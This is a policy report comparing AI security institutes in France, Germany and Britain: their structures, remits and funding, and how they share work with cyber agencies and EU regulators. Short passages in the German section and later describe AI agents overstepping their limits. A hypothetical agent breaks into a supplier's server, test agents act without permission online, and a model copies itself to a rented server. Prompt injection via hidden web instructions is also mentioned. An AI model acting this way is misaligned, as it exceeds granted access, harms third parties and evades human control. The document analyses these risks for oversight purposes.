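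**SEPIA**, which stands for the security of AI products, is a project ANSSI has led since 2025 with Inria, LNE, AMIAD and the laboratories that test security products for the French certification scheme. It covers AI systems in general and cybersecurity products that use AI, such as programs that detect network intrusions. An attacker who knows how such a program learned to recognise intrusions might disguise one as ordinary traffic.

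SEPIA's partners are listing known attacks and the defences against them. They will then develop evaluations and penetration tests, in which a tester tries to break into a product as an attacker would. Independent auditors, whom ANSSI would probably certify, are to run these tests. The project also needs an agreed definition of what to test. ANSSI had set out to provide one in *Cybersécurité des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle*, which was meant to establish which weaknesses of an AI system count as cybersecurity problems and how to fix them.

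SEPIA's tests would therefore measure how well an AI product withstands an attack, whereas UK AISI's cyber ranges measure how well a model can attack other systems. A hospital needs results like SEPIA's when it is choosing software. SEPIA will not provide the evidence about a new model's attack capabilities that a minister needs when deciding whether to warn every hospital about it.

The shared infrastructure may be the most important item on the list because every theme depends on it. It will include hardware, datasets, scripts, testing tools, and rankings of models and agents. The working group intends to review open-source components for it, since reusing them would save time. But INESIA would also need some private tests, as UK AISI has, because developers could train their models to pass the public ones.

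### What INESIA had delivered by late 2026

The roadmap has no public dates for its most important deliverables, so nobody outside the government can tell whether they are late. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, called the roadmap clear and ambitious.

There is little public evidence of finished work. At the time of the roadmap, the SEPIA partners were still listing known attacks. In November 2026 Inria's chief executive, Bruno Sportisse, still described some basic requirements as goals. In Alliancy's *Bruno Sportisse : "L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence"*, he argued that France needed its own criteria and test benches to give developers a reason to talk to its researchers, and he wanted closer relations with those developers. According to Alliancy, evaluation would remain impossible if they refused to share information such as their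 models' parameters.

Sportisse was speaking for Inria, and the SGDSN may have results that it keeps secret. Secret results can still help a minister, but hospitals and banks cannot use them to decide what to repair, and other institutes cannot check them unless France shares them privately.

Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026), which reports on a Franco-German meeting in July 2026, mistakenly calls INESIA a "future" institute almost eighteen months after its launch. This is a small sign of INESIA's low profile, since a journalist would be unlikely to make the same mistake about the British institute.

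### Do the two roles fit together?

The French government made scientific support for AI regulators one of INESIA's main tasks. INESIA also represents France in the international network of institutes. German interest groups, by contrast, want Germany's institute kept apart from regulators to protect developers' trust.

The conflict is limited because the French authorities that will receive INESIA's tools deal mainly with AI products and their uses, such as software that sorts job applications. The AI Office in Brussels supervises the frontier models that the network's members most want to examine, so a developer such as OpenAI has little reason to fear that a test in Paris will lead to a fine from a French regulator.

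A developer may have more reason to worry about Brussels. At their July meeting, the French and German governments also said they wanted to strengthen the AI Office's expertise. If INESIA passed its findings on a frontier model to the AI Office, the developer would in effect be showing the model to its regulator. France could reduce this worry by saying in advance which findings it would pass on and which it would keep confidential.

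Some of the work would serve both roles. For example, a test of whether an agent obeys instructions hidden on a web page is as useful to the Japanese or British institute as it is to a French regulator checking a shopping assistant. The shared infrastructure could support both kinds of testing.

INESIA's projects compete mainly for people's time. Four of the eleven support regulation. Three come under the theme of systemic risks and agents, but only two of them deal with it directly, and the third concerns France's standing in the network. When experts are scarce, regulators' requests are likely to come before research on frontier models because regulators have legal deadlines to meet. This pressure has eased for now. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into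 Force* (2026). INESIA's members could use the extra time to work on frontier models.

The DGE's main job is to help French business, so its involvement brings a commercial interest into INESIA. A damaging finding about a model from Mistral AI, a prominent French developer, would be awkward for the economy ministry. There is no public case of the DGE softening or delaying such a finding, and the SGDSN's role provides some protection. Even so, a rule on who decides about publication would be better than relying on the two offices to agree.

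### The defence council of 14 October 2026

President Emmanuel Macron devoted a defence council to AI on 14 October 2026. At these meetings, the president, senior ministers and military leaders set policy on matters such as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and major crises. Infobae's *Macron reúne un comité de defensa sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the president's office compared AI's strategic importance with that of space and nuclear technology. The participants were to examine AI's security risks in government and business and decide the state's priorities in France and Europe.

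The French technology site Clubic listed Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu, armed forces minister Catherine Vautrin and the chief of the defence staff, General Fabien Mandon, among the expected participants in the meeting. The government had planned it before hackers tampered with the refrigeration of hundreds of supermarkets on the night of 11 to 12 October, pushing temperatures up to 50°C.

Clubic's report, published the next day, reports no decision by the council and does not mention INESIA. The council's discussions are confidential, so it may have taken a decision in private, but there is no public evidence that it gave INESIA a director, more money or a new task. Macron's next public step came on 9 November, when he gathered governments and seven companies behind the Paris call, which supports independent evaluations, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

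The meeting shows one advantage of INESIA's position. The SGDSN co-steers INESIA and also prepares defence councils, the president's security meetings, so if INESIA has a serious finding, it could reach the president through the SGDSN.

### For and against a federation

The obvious argument for the French model is speed. The government did not have to pass a law creating a new body or run a recruitment campaign before the launch, and INESIA could immediately draw on experts in cybersecurity, measurement and computer science. An institute built from scratch might have spent years competing with Inria and ANSSI for the same people.

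The experts also stay close to the practical work their expertise depends on. An ANSSI engineer who deals with real attacks will probably write better tests than one who left for a separate institute three years ago. The arrangement is hard to destroy because the four members would keep their staff and most of their knowledge even if a future government lost interest in INESIA.

The government launched INESIA quickly, but its members needed about another year to produce a roadmap. Some of their cooperation would also have happened without INESIA, since LNE and Inria had made their agreement on AI evaluation eight months before the launch. INESIA is best judged by what its members have done together that they would not have done otherwise, and by late 2026 the roadmap was the clearest public example.

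The lack of a single head is a more serious problem. The July meeting with Germany listed INESIA, the SGDSN and the DGE as separate participants, while Germany's new institute appeared under one name. Foreign partners can manage three French names in a declaration, but in an emergency they need to know whom to call. Developers will also want to know exactly who can see an unreleased model.

Each member also has other work that it may reasonably put ahead of INESIA. Sportisse called evaluation a lasting priority for Inria, but Inria's priorities also include AI for industry and AI that uses fewer resources. ANSSI is due to supervise the cybersecurity of thousands of companies once parliament passes a long-delayed bill.

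France could fix much of this without founding a new institution. The prime minister could appoint one director and reserve a fixed number of engineers for INESIA's work. It would be easier to take them from ANSSI and PEReN, because both already answer to government offices, than from Inria and LNE, whose managers would have to agree to lend people they also need elsewhere.

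## What has Germany founded, and what has it left undecided?

So far Germany has founded AISI Deutschland, a partnership between two existing agencies, with a site in Berlin. Like INESIA, it relies on the staff of older bodies, but the German government calls this a first phase and promises a larger institute later. The government has not decided that institute's legal form, the limits of its remit or its permanent site.

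### From the BSI's research to the August launch

The BSI, Germany's cyber agency, did part of an AI security institute's work before Germany had one. It carries out basic research on AI and develops test criteria and methods for using AI in fields such as autonomous driving, according to the BSI's *Artificial Intelligence*. It also represented Germany at an international meeting on AI standards in Seoul in December 2025, the news agency dpa reports.

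Some campaigners wanted a dedicated institute long before Mythos. In its Bundestag lobby register entry *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kira, a centre for AI risks, calls for an independent scientific institute without regulatory powers.

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI safety institute. Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs the council, which his coalition set up in 2025 to help the government respond quickly to crises and threats. According to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, the institute is meant to assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger wanted world-class experts to quickly test new models such as Mythos and advise the government, and he named the British institute as an example.

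The council planned to start with a "virtual" institution. The BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur would provide its structures and expertise, and the government would look for a site later. The next day Susanne Dehmel, of the digital industry association Bitkom (2026), said Germany was drawing level with countries such as Britain, the United States and France. This was premature, at least for Britain, whose institute had been testing models for more than two years.

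In early August, a spokesperson for the digital ministry reportedly confirmed that the core of the institute was already working. According to Pralle and colleagues, the institute was also in contact with its French and British counterparts and the European Commission's AI Office. The digital and interior ministries jointly announced the formal launch on 31 August. The launch gave a name and a site to work that had already begun, so its date is a poor guide to how ready the institute was. Almost four weeks after the announcement, dpa still described the institute as under construction.

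### Security at one agency, safety at another

The BSI handles security, which means protecting an AI system and its data from attack and misuse. The Bundesnetzagentur handles safety, which includes unintended errors. dpa-AFX, dpa's financial news service, gives the examples of a self-driving car that detects an obstacle too late and a medical AI that misses a tumour on an X-ray.

The agencies were already preparing to work together in March 2026, when BSI (2026) told the Bundestag that it supported plans to link its technical expertise closely with the Bundesnetzagentur's new role in supervising AI products.

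The division works well for ordinary products because people broadly agree on what those products should do. A car should stop for an obstacle, and a diagnostic program should find the tumour. The division works less well for loss of control, which the institute is also examining, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). A model that evades its overseers may be doing something nobody intended, which makes it a safety problem. But the specialists in computer intrusion who may be best able to study it are more likely to work at the BSI.

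Suppose a haulage company tells an AI agent to check its network for weaknesses. The agent finds a password in an old file, tries it and gets into a supplier's server, where it reads customer records before anyone notices. Nobody had tampered with the agent or told it to attack the supplier.

The supplier would see this as a break-in and need to know how the agent got in, what it read and whether it left anything behind. The BSI is the natural agency to help with that. For the haulage company, the agent made an unintended error, so the case belongs to the Bundesnetzagentur. Taken literally, the German definition of security is about protecting the AI system, so it doesn't cover a case where that system is the intruder.

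The cause may also be unclear at first. If an attacker had hidden instructions in the old file and the agent had followed them, the supplier's logs could look exactly the same, but the case would be one of misuse and would belong to the BSI. Investigators can only tell the two cases apart after much of the analysis, so dividing cases by cause cannot settle who should begin it.

In its report on the launch, dpa-AFX noted that the boundary is not always clear and cited Anthropic and OpenAI models that had unexpectedly entered real companies' systems during tests.

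The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, told Der Spiegel that AI developers in both the United States and China give security far too little attention, according to dpa-AFX's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor* (2026). She called for rules that establish what an AI agent is, who owns it, who gave it its task and what it may do. With that information, the supplier in the example could quickly find out whom to call.

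Plattner also wants a body to check compliance with these rules. AISI Deutschland could not do this under its present mandate, because the government has ruled out a regulatory role for it.

A simple rule would fix the most urgent part of the problem: the BSI leads whenever an agent enters someone else's system, and immediately brings in the Bundesnetzagentur to examine why the agent did it. No such rule appears in public accounts of the launch. The division between the two agencies would matter less if the institute had its own staff, because the same team could investigate both the break-in and the error.

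### A narrow laboratory or a broad institute?

The main dispute about the institute's remit is whether it should study only the most serious dangers of frontier models or AI's effects on society more widely.

Bitkom's position paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) proposes that the institute only do research and brief the government on what frontier models can do, how well their safeguards work and how they affect the country. It lists four priorities: offensive cyber capabilities, misuse to develop weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. This remit is narrow compared with the whole field of AI policy, but considerably broader than the cybersecurity focus of the June decision.

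Bitkom would exclude labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics from the institute's remit because other bodies already handle them. It also believes a limited remit would help the institute resist political capture and protect its technical reputation. In its view, that reputation persuades developers to share unreleased models, since they benefit from the testers' skill.

Pralle and colleagues add that uncertainty about the remit is itself a problem, because a developer deciding whether to share an unreleased model needs to know whether the institute will remain a scientific partner or might later move into regulation.

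Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want a much broader institute. According to Wählisch, it would also cover privacy, ethics, how well people supervise AI systems, and how employers, health services, public bodies and the police use them. He sees the dispute as a choice between a specialist laboratory and a public institution that examines how AI affects people.

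Three people from DFKI and four from Oxford, Freiburg and the CISPA centre for information security have written a detailed concept for a German institute. Its guiding principle, according to CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, is to enable AI rather than slow it down. Kevin Baum, one of the seven, says another isolated centre would fragment the field further. He wants "a roof with interfaces" to standards bodies, AI developers, industry, science, politics and authorities such as the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur.

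There are good reasons for a broad remit. A faulty program that rejects a job applicant harms that person even if the program is far from the frontier. Bitkom is right that other authorities are responsible for such cases, but they may not have engineers who can test the program. Some subjects also overlap. For example, human oversight, on the DFKI researchers' list, is closely related to loss of control, on Bitkom's.

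The strongest objection to a broad mandate is that a new institute will have few experts. If they have to examine hiring software, hospital systems and police databases as well as frontier models, they may do none of it well. Britain began with a broader list of subjects that included bias, but the government later dropped bias as a focus.

Both sides have interests in the outcome, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong. Bitkom represents more than 2,300 companies, including almost all the large global technology firms. Many of its members would prefer an institute that did not examine how they use AI on employees and customers. DFKI and CISPA could gain research partnerships from a broad institute, and both have sites in Saarbrücken, one of the cities that competed to host it.

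The narrow remit seems the better choice for the first few years. Germany already has authorities for data protection and labour law, but Bitkom's paper says the government lacks a detailed enough picture of frontier models. The institute could still help those authorities with technical questions. Bitkom suggests a similar arrangement for AI competitiveness and data centres, where other parts of government would do the work and consult the institute's experts.

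A remit limited to frontier models also needs a definition of the frontier. Pralle and colleagues argue against looking only at the general-purpose models that the EU AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. A specialised model trained on genomes, for example, might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They also warn that too wide a definition would overextend the institute. A practical test would be whether a model could cause comparable harm, whatever its size or design.

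The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, wants the institute to combine expertise from science, industry, supervision and testing. Its members already develop ways of testing AI, so they have a commercial interest in such work. The proposal would give the institute more practical expertise, but would also link it more closely to the supervisors that Bitkom wants to keep at a distance.

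The government has not fully adopted any of these positions. It plans to expand the institute's subjects and capacity in a second phase, and wants it to pass security-relevant findings to businesses and civil society. It also wants the institute to advise on AI's opportunities, including its economic potential, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bundesregierung siedelt KI-Sicherheitsinstitut in Berlin an* (2026). This could blur the institute's purpose, because staff who must promote a technology's benefits may find it harder to deliver bad news about it.

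In September, Thomas Jarzombek, parliamentary state secretary at the digital ministry, told the Bundestag that the institute should be a team that could also help and fend off attacks, rather than a classic authority. But Bitkom's paper explicitly excludes operational defence from the institute's briefing work. The difference affects whom the institute hires, because a team that helps a hospital during an attack must be on call at night, while researchers need months of uninterrupted work.

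### What a company could do that an authority could not

Bitkom wants the institute to be a GmbH, or limited liability company, owned by the federal government. German lawyers call this formal privatisation, in which the state keeps the task and changes only the organisation that carries it out. Pralle and colleagues also consider this promising and point to SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. SPRIND is a government-owned GmbH that funds high-risk projects and has had its own law since 2023.

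The main attraction of a company is freedom in hiring, because public-sector pay agreements would not bind it in the same way as an authority. Another rule normally stops federally funded bodies from paying staff more than comparable federal employees earn, but SPRIND's law lets it make exceptions for compelling reasons.

A company could also have more freedom with its budget. Federal money normally has to be spent within the budget year, but German budget law allows exceptions that let a body keep money for later years and move it between approved purposes. SPRIND can do this with 30% of its annual federal allocation. If a developer postponed a model from December to February, an institute with the same freedom could keep the money to test it the following year.

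A GmbH does not get any of these freedoms automatically. It needs a law like SPRIND's. Bitkom proposes that the cabinet quickly found the company and that a law then provide the pay exemption and, in the medium term, access to classified material. Until that law passed, the institute would still have to follow the restrictive pay rule and would lack the access to classified material that some weapons and cyber tests require.

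A GmbH may not be necessary, because Germany has already given research institutions outside the universities similar freedom with their budgets. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a public-law body could also have a GmbH's other advantages. The best argument for a GmbH is that the government can use SPRIND as a model.

The disadvantage is weaker parliamentary control. As sole owner, the government would appoint the managing director and could give instructions and demand information. Pralle and colleagues think these powers can preserve democratic accountability, but members of the Bundestag would have to rely on ministers to use them. If the institute kept quiet about a dangerous model, a minister might tell parliament that the company decides what to publish.

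Giving the institute freedom over its budget would further weaken parliament's control. The Bundestag could still cut the next year's allocation, but the institute could keep operating for a while on money it had saved.

The Bundestag can limit these losses because the institute needs a law to gain most of the advantages of a GmbH. The Bundestag could require a public annual report and a regular hearing with the director, and give a small committee access to secret findings. Adding these conditions after the institute had received its freedoms would be much harder.

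Members of parliament have had little to examine so far. In July 2026 the government told them it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term legal structure.

### Protecting the institute's findings

A GmbH would not by itself make the institute scientifically independent, because its owner could still give it instructions. Wählisch proposes stable funding, transparent research priorities and freedom to publish inconvenient findings. He accepts that politicians must decide which risks are tolerable, but argues that scientific results should not depend on whether they suit a ministry. He cites the United States as a warning, because a new administration there redirected the US institute within months of taking office.

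Freedom to publish is the most important of these protections, but it needs limits. It would not cover working instructions for an attack or a developer's trade secrets. The institute could, however, have the right to publish its overall conclusion after a fixed period, during which the government and the developer could ask it to remove specific details. The ministry could then delay the conclusion for a few weeks but not suppress it.

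Bitkom relies more on the institute's reputation and a clear mission. It wants an internationally respected technical head and favours placing the institute under the digital ministry, with other ministries involved. One lead ministry would make decisions faster than the present two, but having two may make it harder for one minister to suppress a finding.

Bitkom wants the government to release the institute's money in stages, strictly on the condition that the institute recruits top experts. This would protect taxpayers from funding an institute without staff, but it could weaken the institute's independence. If the ministry judged which experts were good enough, it could use that power to put pressure on the institute. It would be safer to have a panel of outside scientists judge the experts.

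The institute also needs protection from the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI registered its support for a German institute with the Bundestag in August 2026. Its *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026) offers the company's experience from abroad. That experience is useful because OpenAI has worked with the British institute for years, and there is nothing improper about offering it in a public register. But a company should not help design the rules by which the institute will later judge its models unless others can see what it proposed.

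Wählisch also wants the government to decide in advance what happens when the institute finds a serious danger. The government would have to specify which authority can demand a correction, when to involve other agencies and when to tell the public. These rules would support the institute's independence because staff would not have to negotiate every warning with a minister or a developer.

The institute's own tests also need outside scrutiny. In July, agents that UK AISI was testing acted without permission on the open internet. Wählisch wants an independent process for reviewing such serious incidents. In Germany, the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur could not credibly run that process while they formed the core of the institute, because they would be investigating their own work.

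### The competition to host the institute

Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken all wanted the institute, and each had a reasonable case.

| City | Main argument |
|---|---|
| Munich | Technology companies and a strong research community |
| Berlin | Close to the federal ministries |
| Darmstadt | Expertise in engineering and cybersecurity |
| Saarbrücken | A concentration of AI and computer science research |

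Saarbrücken campaigned especially hard to host the institute. It has a university, DFKI, CISPA, two Max Planck Institutes and branch offices of the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur. Saarland's premier, Anke Rehlinger, offered financial help, which could include covering the institute's rent for a time. Several of the state's research institutions supported the bid in a letter.

The government chose Berlin as the institute's location. The digital and interior ministries and the chancellery took part in the decision, and dts Nachrichtenagentur suggests they wanted the institute close to the government's work. Pralle and colleagues find this convincing because the staff will have to brief several ministries, sometimes at short notice and with classified material. They compare the choice with the foreign intelligence service's decision to move its headquarters from Pullach, near Munich, to Berlin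 for similar reasons.

Berlin makes the most sense if the institute mainly advises ministers. If it becomes a large research laboratory, being close to other researchers will matter more, and Saarbrücken or Munich would be more attractive. The government chose a site for the first phase only, before deciding what kind of institute it wanted.

Regional politics may reopen the question. Germany has long spread federal institutions across the country, and Saarland presents its bid as part of its transition to a technology economy. After the decision, the state's economy minister said he would have preferred a single decision on the whole institute, made strictly on merit, and that Saarland would try again in the second phase.

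Berlin now has an advantage it lacked in the summer, because new employees will settle there and some may leave if the institute moves. A second site for research would avoid that risk, but it would split a small team between two cities.

### The position in December 2026

| Question | Latest public position |
|---|---|
| Head | Still open on 25 September, according to dpa, with no sign of an appointment by December |
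| Site | Berlin for the first phase, undecided for the second |
| Legal form | Undecided, with a GmbH as a leading proposal |
| Second phase | More subjects and greater capacity planned, but no public start date or precise limits |

These decisions depend on one another. Bitkom wants the search for a technical head to come first, because a respected scientist would attract the founding team. But a candidate will want to know what the institute may pay, whether it can publish its findings and which ministry is in charge. The government can't answer all of this until it has chosen a legal form. If it wants the institute to have the freedoms that SPRIND has, the Bundestag will also have to pass a law.

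The government could appoint a head before the law is ready and give that person a say in drafting it. Bitkom attributes much of UK AISI's success in recruitment to its early technical leaders, which supports this approach. The candidate would be taking a risk, because the Bundestag might not grant the freedoms the government had promised. A written commitment from the chancellor to seek a pay exemption and a right to publish would make that risk easier to accept.

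## How do the institutes share work with cyber agencies and AI regulators?

An AI security institute can discover that a model is dangerous, but other bodies deal with most of the consequences. Cyber agencies warn organisations that are vulnerable to attack and help those under attack, while regulators enforce the law against companies. France and Germany also share a regulator in Brussels, the AI Office, which has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

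### What the cyber agencies do and may order

The NCSC, ANSSI and the BSI all publish warnings, help with serious attacks and set security standards. They differ mainly in what they can order companies to do.

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its work is almost entirely advisory. It can tell a power company that its software is unsafe, but it cannot fine the company for ignoring the warning. Regulations from 2018 leave such fines to each sector's regulator. The NCSC also backs Cyber Essentials, a certificate for organisations with basic protections.

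ANSSI's director general, Vincent Strubel, told Clubic in mid-2026 that his agency recommends measures, audits critical systems and steps in during major crises. Alliancy's *Selon l'ANSSI, 2025 marquée par la montée des menaces* reports that the agency recorded 1,366 incidents in 2025 and issued 499 "security visas" for products and services. Since 2023, French law has required software publishers to tell ANSSI and their own customers about any significant flaw in their products. If a publisher doesn't, ANSSI can order it to inform its customers and can make the flaw public.

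The BSI describes its task as prevention, detection and reaction for government, business and society. It supervises far more companies than ANSSI does because Germany put the EU's NIS 2 cybersecurity directive into national law in December 2025. The German rules now cover about 29,500 organisations, and the BSI can demand evidence that they comply. In France, requests for exceptional access to encrypted messages have delayed the equivalent bill, according to Clubic.

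The BSI can also warn the public about insecure products by name, examine products on or about to reach the market, and demand technical information from their makers. In a statement to the Bundestag on the draft NIS 2 law, it complained that it could not use its knowledge of attackers and their tools outside the government's own networks. It was particularly worried about malicious software that attackers install in advance and leave inactive until a crisis.

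Legislators designed these powers for insecure products and careless operators, and an AI model that is good at breaking into other companies' software is neither. A cyber agency may therefore have some power over the company whose software is vulnerable, or over the hospital that uses it, but very little over the model's developer. The most likely exception is the BSI's right to examine products, though it is uncertain whether this would cover a model running on an American company's servers.

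### Where a cyber agency's knowledge runs out

Cyberattacks are the largest area of shared work. An institute can measure whether a model completes an attack on a simulated network, and a cyber agency knows how closely the simulation resembles real networks. They need both pieces of information to judge how serious the threat is.

If a chatbot gives useful advice on growing a pathogen, a cyber agency may have no software flaw to repair or network to defend, and its engineers cannot tell whether the advice would work. UK AISI tests for this danger itself and has ties to defence scientists who can help. None of INESIA's four members specialises in biology, although the SGDSN, which co-steers it, coordinates French planning for chemical and biological emergencies. Germany has experts on biological threats at the Robert Koch Institute, its public health agency, but AISI Deutschland's core members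 are only the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur. It is unclear from public accounts of the German institute's launch who would judge a biological finding.

Loss of control falls partly within a cyber agency's expertise. If a model copies itself to a rented server during a test, the agency can help find the copy and shut it down, much as it would with an intruder's software. It is less well placed to explain why the model made the copy or whether the next version will do the same. Answering those questions requires studying the model, ideally with the developer's help.

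### Three ways of connecting the two

Britain's institute and its cyber agency, the NCSC, are separate but do some work together. In September 2025 the NCSC published a post, written with the institute, about whether companies could handle reports of bypassed AI safeguards the way they already handle reports of software flaws. The October 2026 plan for containing incidents with AI agents also involves both bodies. There seems to be no published agreement on which of them leads, what the institute must pass on or how quickly.

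The separation lets UK AISI study biology and loss of control without having to justify them as cybersecurity. It also keeps a little distance between developers and GCHQ, an intelligence agency. This matters when a test reveals a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, because GCHQ has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws or keep them for intelligence work. GCHQ says it prefers to disclose them, but a developer might reasonably ask whether a flaw found by its model would enter that process.

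France's cyber agency, ANSSI, is one of INESIA's four members, which makes it easier to pass on findings. ANSSI is part of the SGDSN, so a serious cyber finding by its engineers would already be within the right organisation. ANSSI's SEPIA project is an example of this arrangement. ANSSI and PEReN also plan to work with Viginum, the French service that tracks foreign interference online, on tests for detectors of AI-generated content, according to LeMagIT.

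ANSSI can do some of its AI work without INESIA. Strubel told Clubic that his agency tests AI technologies in general for their effect on cybersecurity. He criticised what he called an obsession with Mythos, saying other models would soon match it. He is probably right, but his remarks leave unclear which tests ANSSI would carry out in its own name and which for INESIA.

Germany has gone furthest in joining its AI security institute with its cyber agency, since the BSI makes up half of the institute's core. The BSI already had relevant staff before the launch. Kühn (2025), in *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, describes a BSI site in Saarbrücken with about 30 employees and two AI units, one for the security of AI and one for assessment methods and consumer protection.

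The clearest written rules on how the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur work together are in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the German law that implements the EU AI Act. These rules concern the agencies' duties as regulators. For example, the Bundesnetzagentur and the authority that will enforce the EU's rules on secure digital products must agree on common criteria for checking the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. The BSI stands in for that authority until the government names one. No comparable public rules cover how the two agencies should test a frontier model together.

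### What EU law adds for France and Germany

The AI Act distinguishes models, such as GPT-6 Astra, from the systems that companies build with them, such as a program that sorts job applications. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and national authorities supervise most systems. Britain is outside this arrangement, but a British developer must follow the Act if it sells in the EU.

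Under the Act, only the Commission can enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers, which it does through the AI Office. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with systemic risk, who must test their models, protect them from theft and reduce serious risks.

The AI Office can proceed in steps:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can request access through an interface or to the source code.
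3. It can ask the developer to comply with the Act or to reduce a risk. A request to reduce a risk requires an evaluation that has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk.
4. It can restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a much stronger power than any national institute has. However, developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties. The definition of systemic risk also refers to harm to the Union market, as Pralle and colleagues point out, so it may not cover a danger to a single country. For example, a model that could break into software used only by German town halls might concern the German government but fall outside the EU definition.

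National authorities deal with AI systems. In Germany the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible unless the law names someone else, which it often does:

| AI system | Supervisor in Germany |
|---|---|
| Most systems | Bundesnetzagentur |
| A bank's system for a regulated financial activity | BaFin, the financial supervisor |
| AI in products such as medical devices | The existing authority for that product |
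| High-risk systems for police, border control and courts | An independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur |
| Systems that the federal states' own public bodies use | State authorities |

Germany had other options besides the Bundesnetzagentur. A study published by the Bertelsmann Stiftung in 2024 considered the BSI, the competition authority, the data protection commissioner and a new body. France spread the work more widely, designating at least 16 authorities in September 2025, according to LeMagIT.

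Neither level of regulator has much power over a model that is still being developed. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model or system reaches the market. The Act also exempts AI systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An institute therefore does its most useful testing before a model reaches the market, when regulators have the least power over it.

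### Can developers trust the German separation?

Invest in Berlin reports that AISI Deutschland is officially described as a "think and do tank". The German government wants the institute to be non-regulatory chiefly because it needs developers to show it their unreleased models voluntarily. Another reason is that the European Commission has exclusive power to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, so Germany could not simply give its institute that job.

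The difficulty is that both agencies at the institute's core, the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur, have enforcement powers, as the government knew from the start. The BSI supervises companies' information security. When the government announced the decision in June, a BSI spokesperson said that the Bundesnetzagentur would become the central supervisor under the AI Act, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*.

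Pralle and colleagues describe a risk that details of a model a developer voluntarily shares with the institute could lead the European Commission to investigate. The institute relies on staff from the Bundesnetzagentur, which cannot enforce the rules for general-purpose models but can ask the Commission to do so when this would help with its own supervision.

The implementing law gives developers some reason to worry. It requires the supervisory authorities to tell one another about findings that may matter for their work. They may also exchange trade secrets if strictly necessary for their tasks, and use them in their proceedings. The law's rules on responsibilities, cooperation and powers do not mention AISI Deutschland, so they leave open whether an engineer on loan to the institute must keep a discovery confidential to the institute or treat it as information the Bundesnetzagentur holds.

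Developers take only a modest risk when they share information with the institute about models already on sale, because the AI Office can demand the same information directly. The risk is greater for unreleased models, which the institute most needs to see. The BSI has assured developers that the institute will not regulate, but that assurance does not bind the rest of either agency.

Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute should share only general findings with the two agencies, and nothing that identifies a developer or could serve as evidence against one. This would reassure companies, but it is hard to arrange while the agencies supply the institute's staff. A general finding such as "Some new models can attack this type of hospital software" would also give the agencies enough information to warn hospitals, but not enough for a regulator to examine the model.

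A better rule would keep developers' information from enforcement staff unless people or essential services are in serious and immediate danger. The government could publish this exception in advance and name the official who may use it. Some developers would still object, but they would know the terms before sharing anything.

### One finding, three countries

Suppose an institute is testing a model a month before its release, and the model repeatedly breaks into a common type of software that hospitals use to exchange X-rays. The flaw was previously unknown, and it leaves thousands of hospitals open to attack. The AI developer could strengthen the model's safeguards, and the software maker could repair the flaw.

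UK AISI would report the finding to the developer, as it normally does with weaknesses it finds, and to ministers. It would need the NCSC to contact the software maker and warn hospitals. How much it could tell the NCSC about an unreleased model would depend on the secret terms of its confidentiality agreements with the developer. The NCSC could send hospitals practical advice without naming the model. If the developer decided to release the model unchanged, no British authority would have a specific power to make the developer wait or add safeguards.

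In France, how a flaw in hospital software is reported would depend on who found it. ANSSI's engineers could alert their colleagues, who would warn hospitals and contact the software maker. If the maker didn't tell its customers, ANSSI could order it to. Researchers at Inria would first have to report the flaw to ANSSI, and INESIA has published no rule on how quickly they must do so. ANSSI's power over the software maker would not extend to the AI developer, because the flaw is in the hospital software and the AI model is working as designed.

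In Germany the BSI would probably lead, because the problem concerns security against attack. It could warn hospitals, name the product publicly and demand information from the software maker. The institute would brief the digital and interior ministries. Bitkom wants the institute's regular reports to go to the chancellery, the defence ministry and the National Security Council as well. If specialists at the Bundesnetzagentur found the problem while looking for unintended errors, they would have to recognise it as a case for the BSI.

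The AI developer would face similar rules in France and Germany. The AI Office has no clear power to stop a model's release, but it could investigate afterwards if the risk were systemic at EU level. The Bundesnetzagentur and its French counterparts could request an investigation, and a panel of independent scientists can send the office a formal alert. The institutes have no formal right to do either, although they can write to the office.

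| | UK | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it | Developer, ministers, NCSC | SGDSN, DGE, ANSSI | BSI, Bundesnetzagentur, two ministries |
| Who warns hospitals | NCSC | ANSSI | BSI |
| Power over the software maker | NCSC can only advise | ANSSI can order it to inform customers | BSI can demand information and issue a public warning |
| Power over the AI developer before release | None | None that is clear | None that is clear |
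| Power over the AI developer after release | None | AI Office, for systemic risks | AI Office, for systemic risks |
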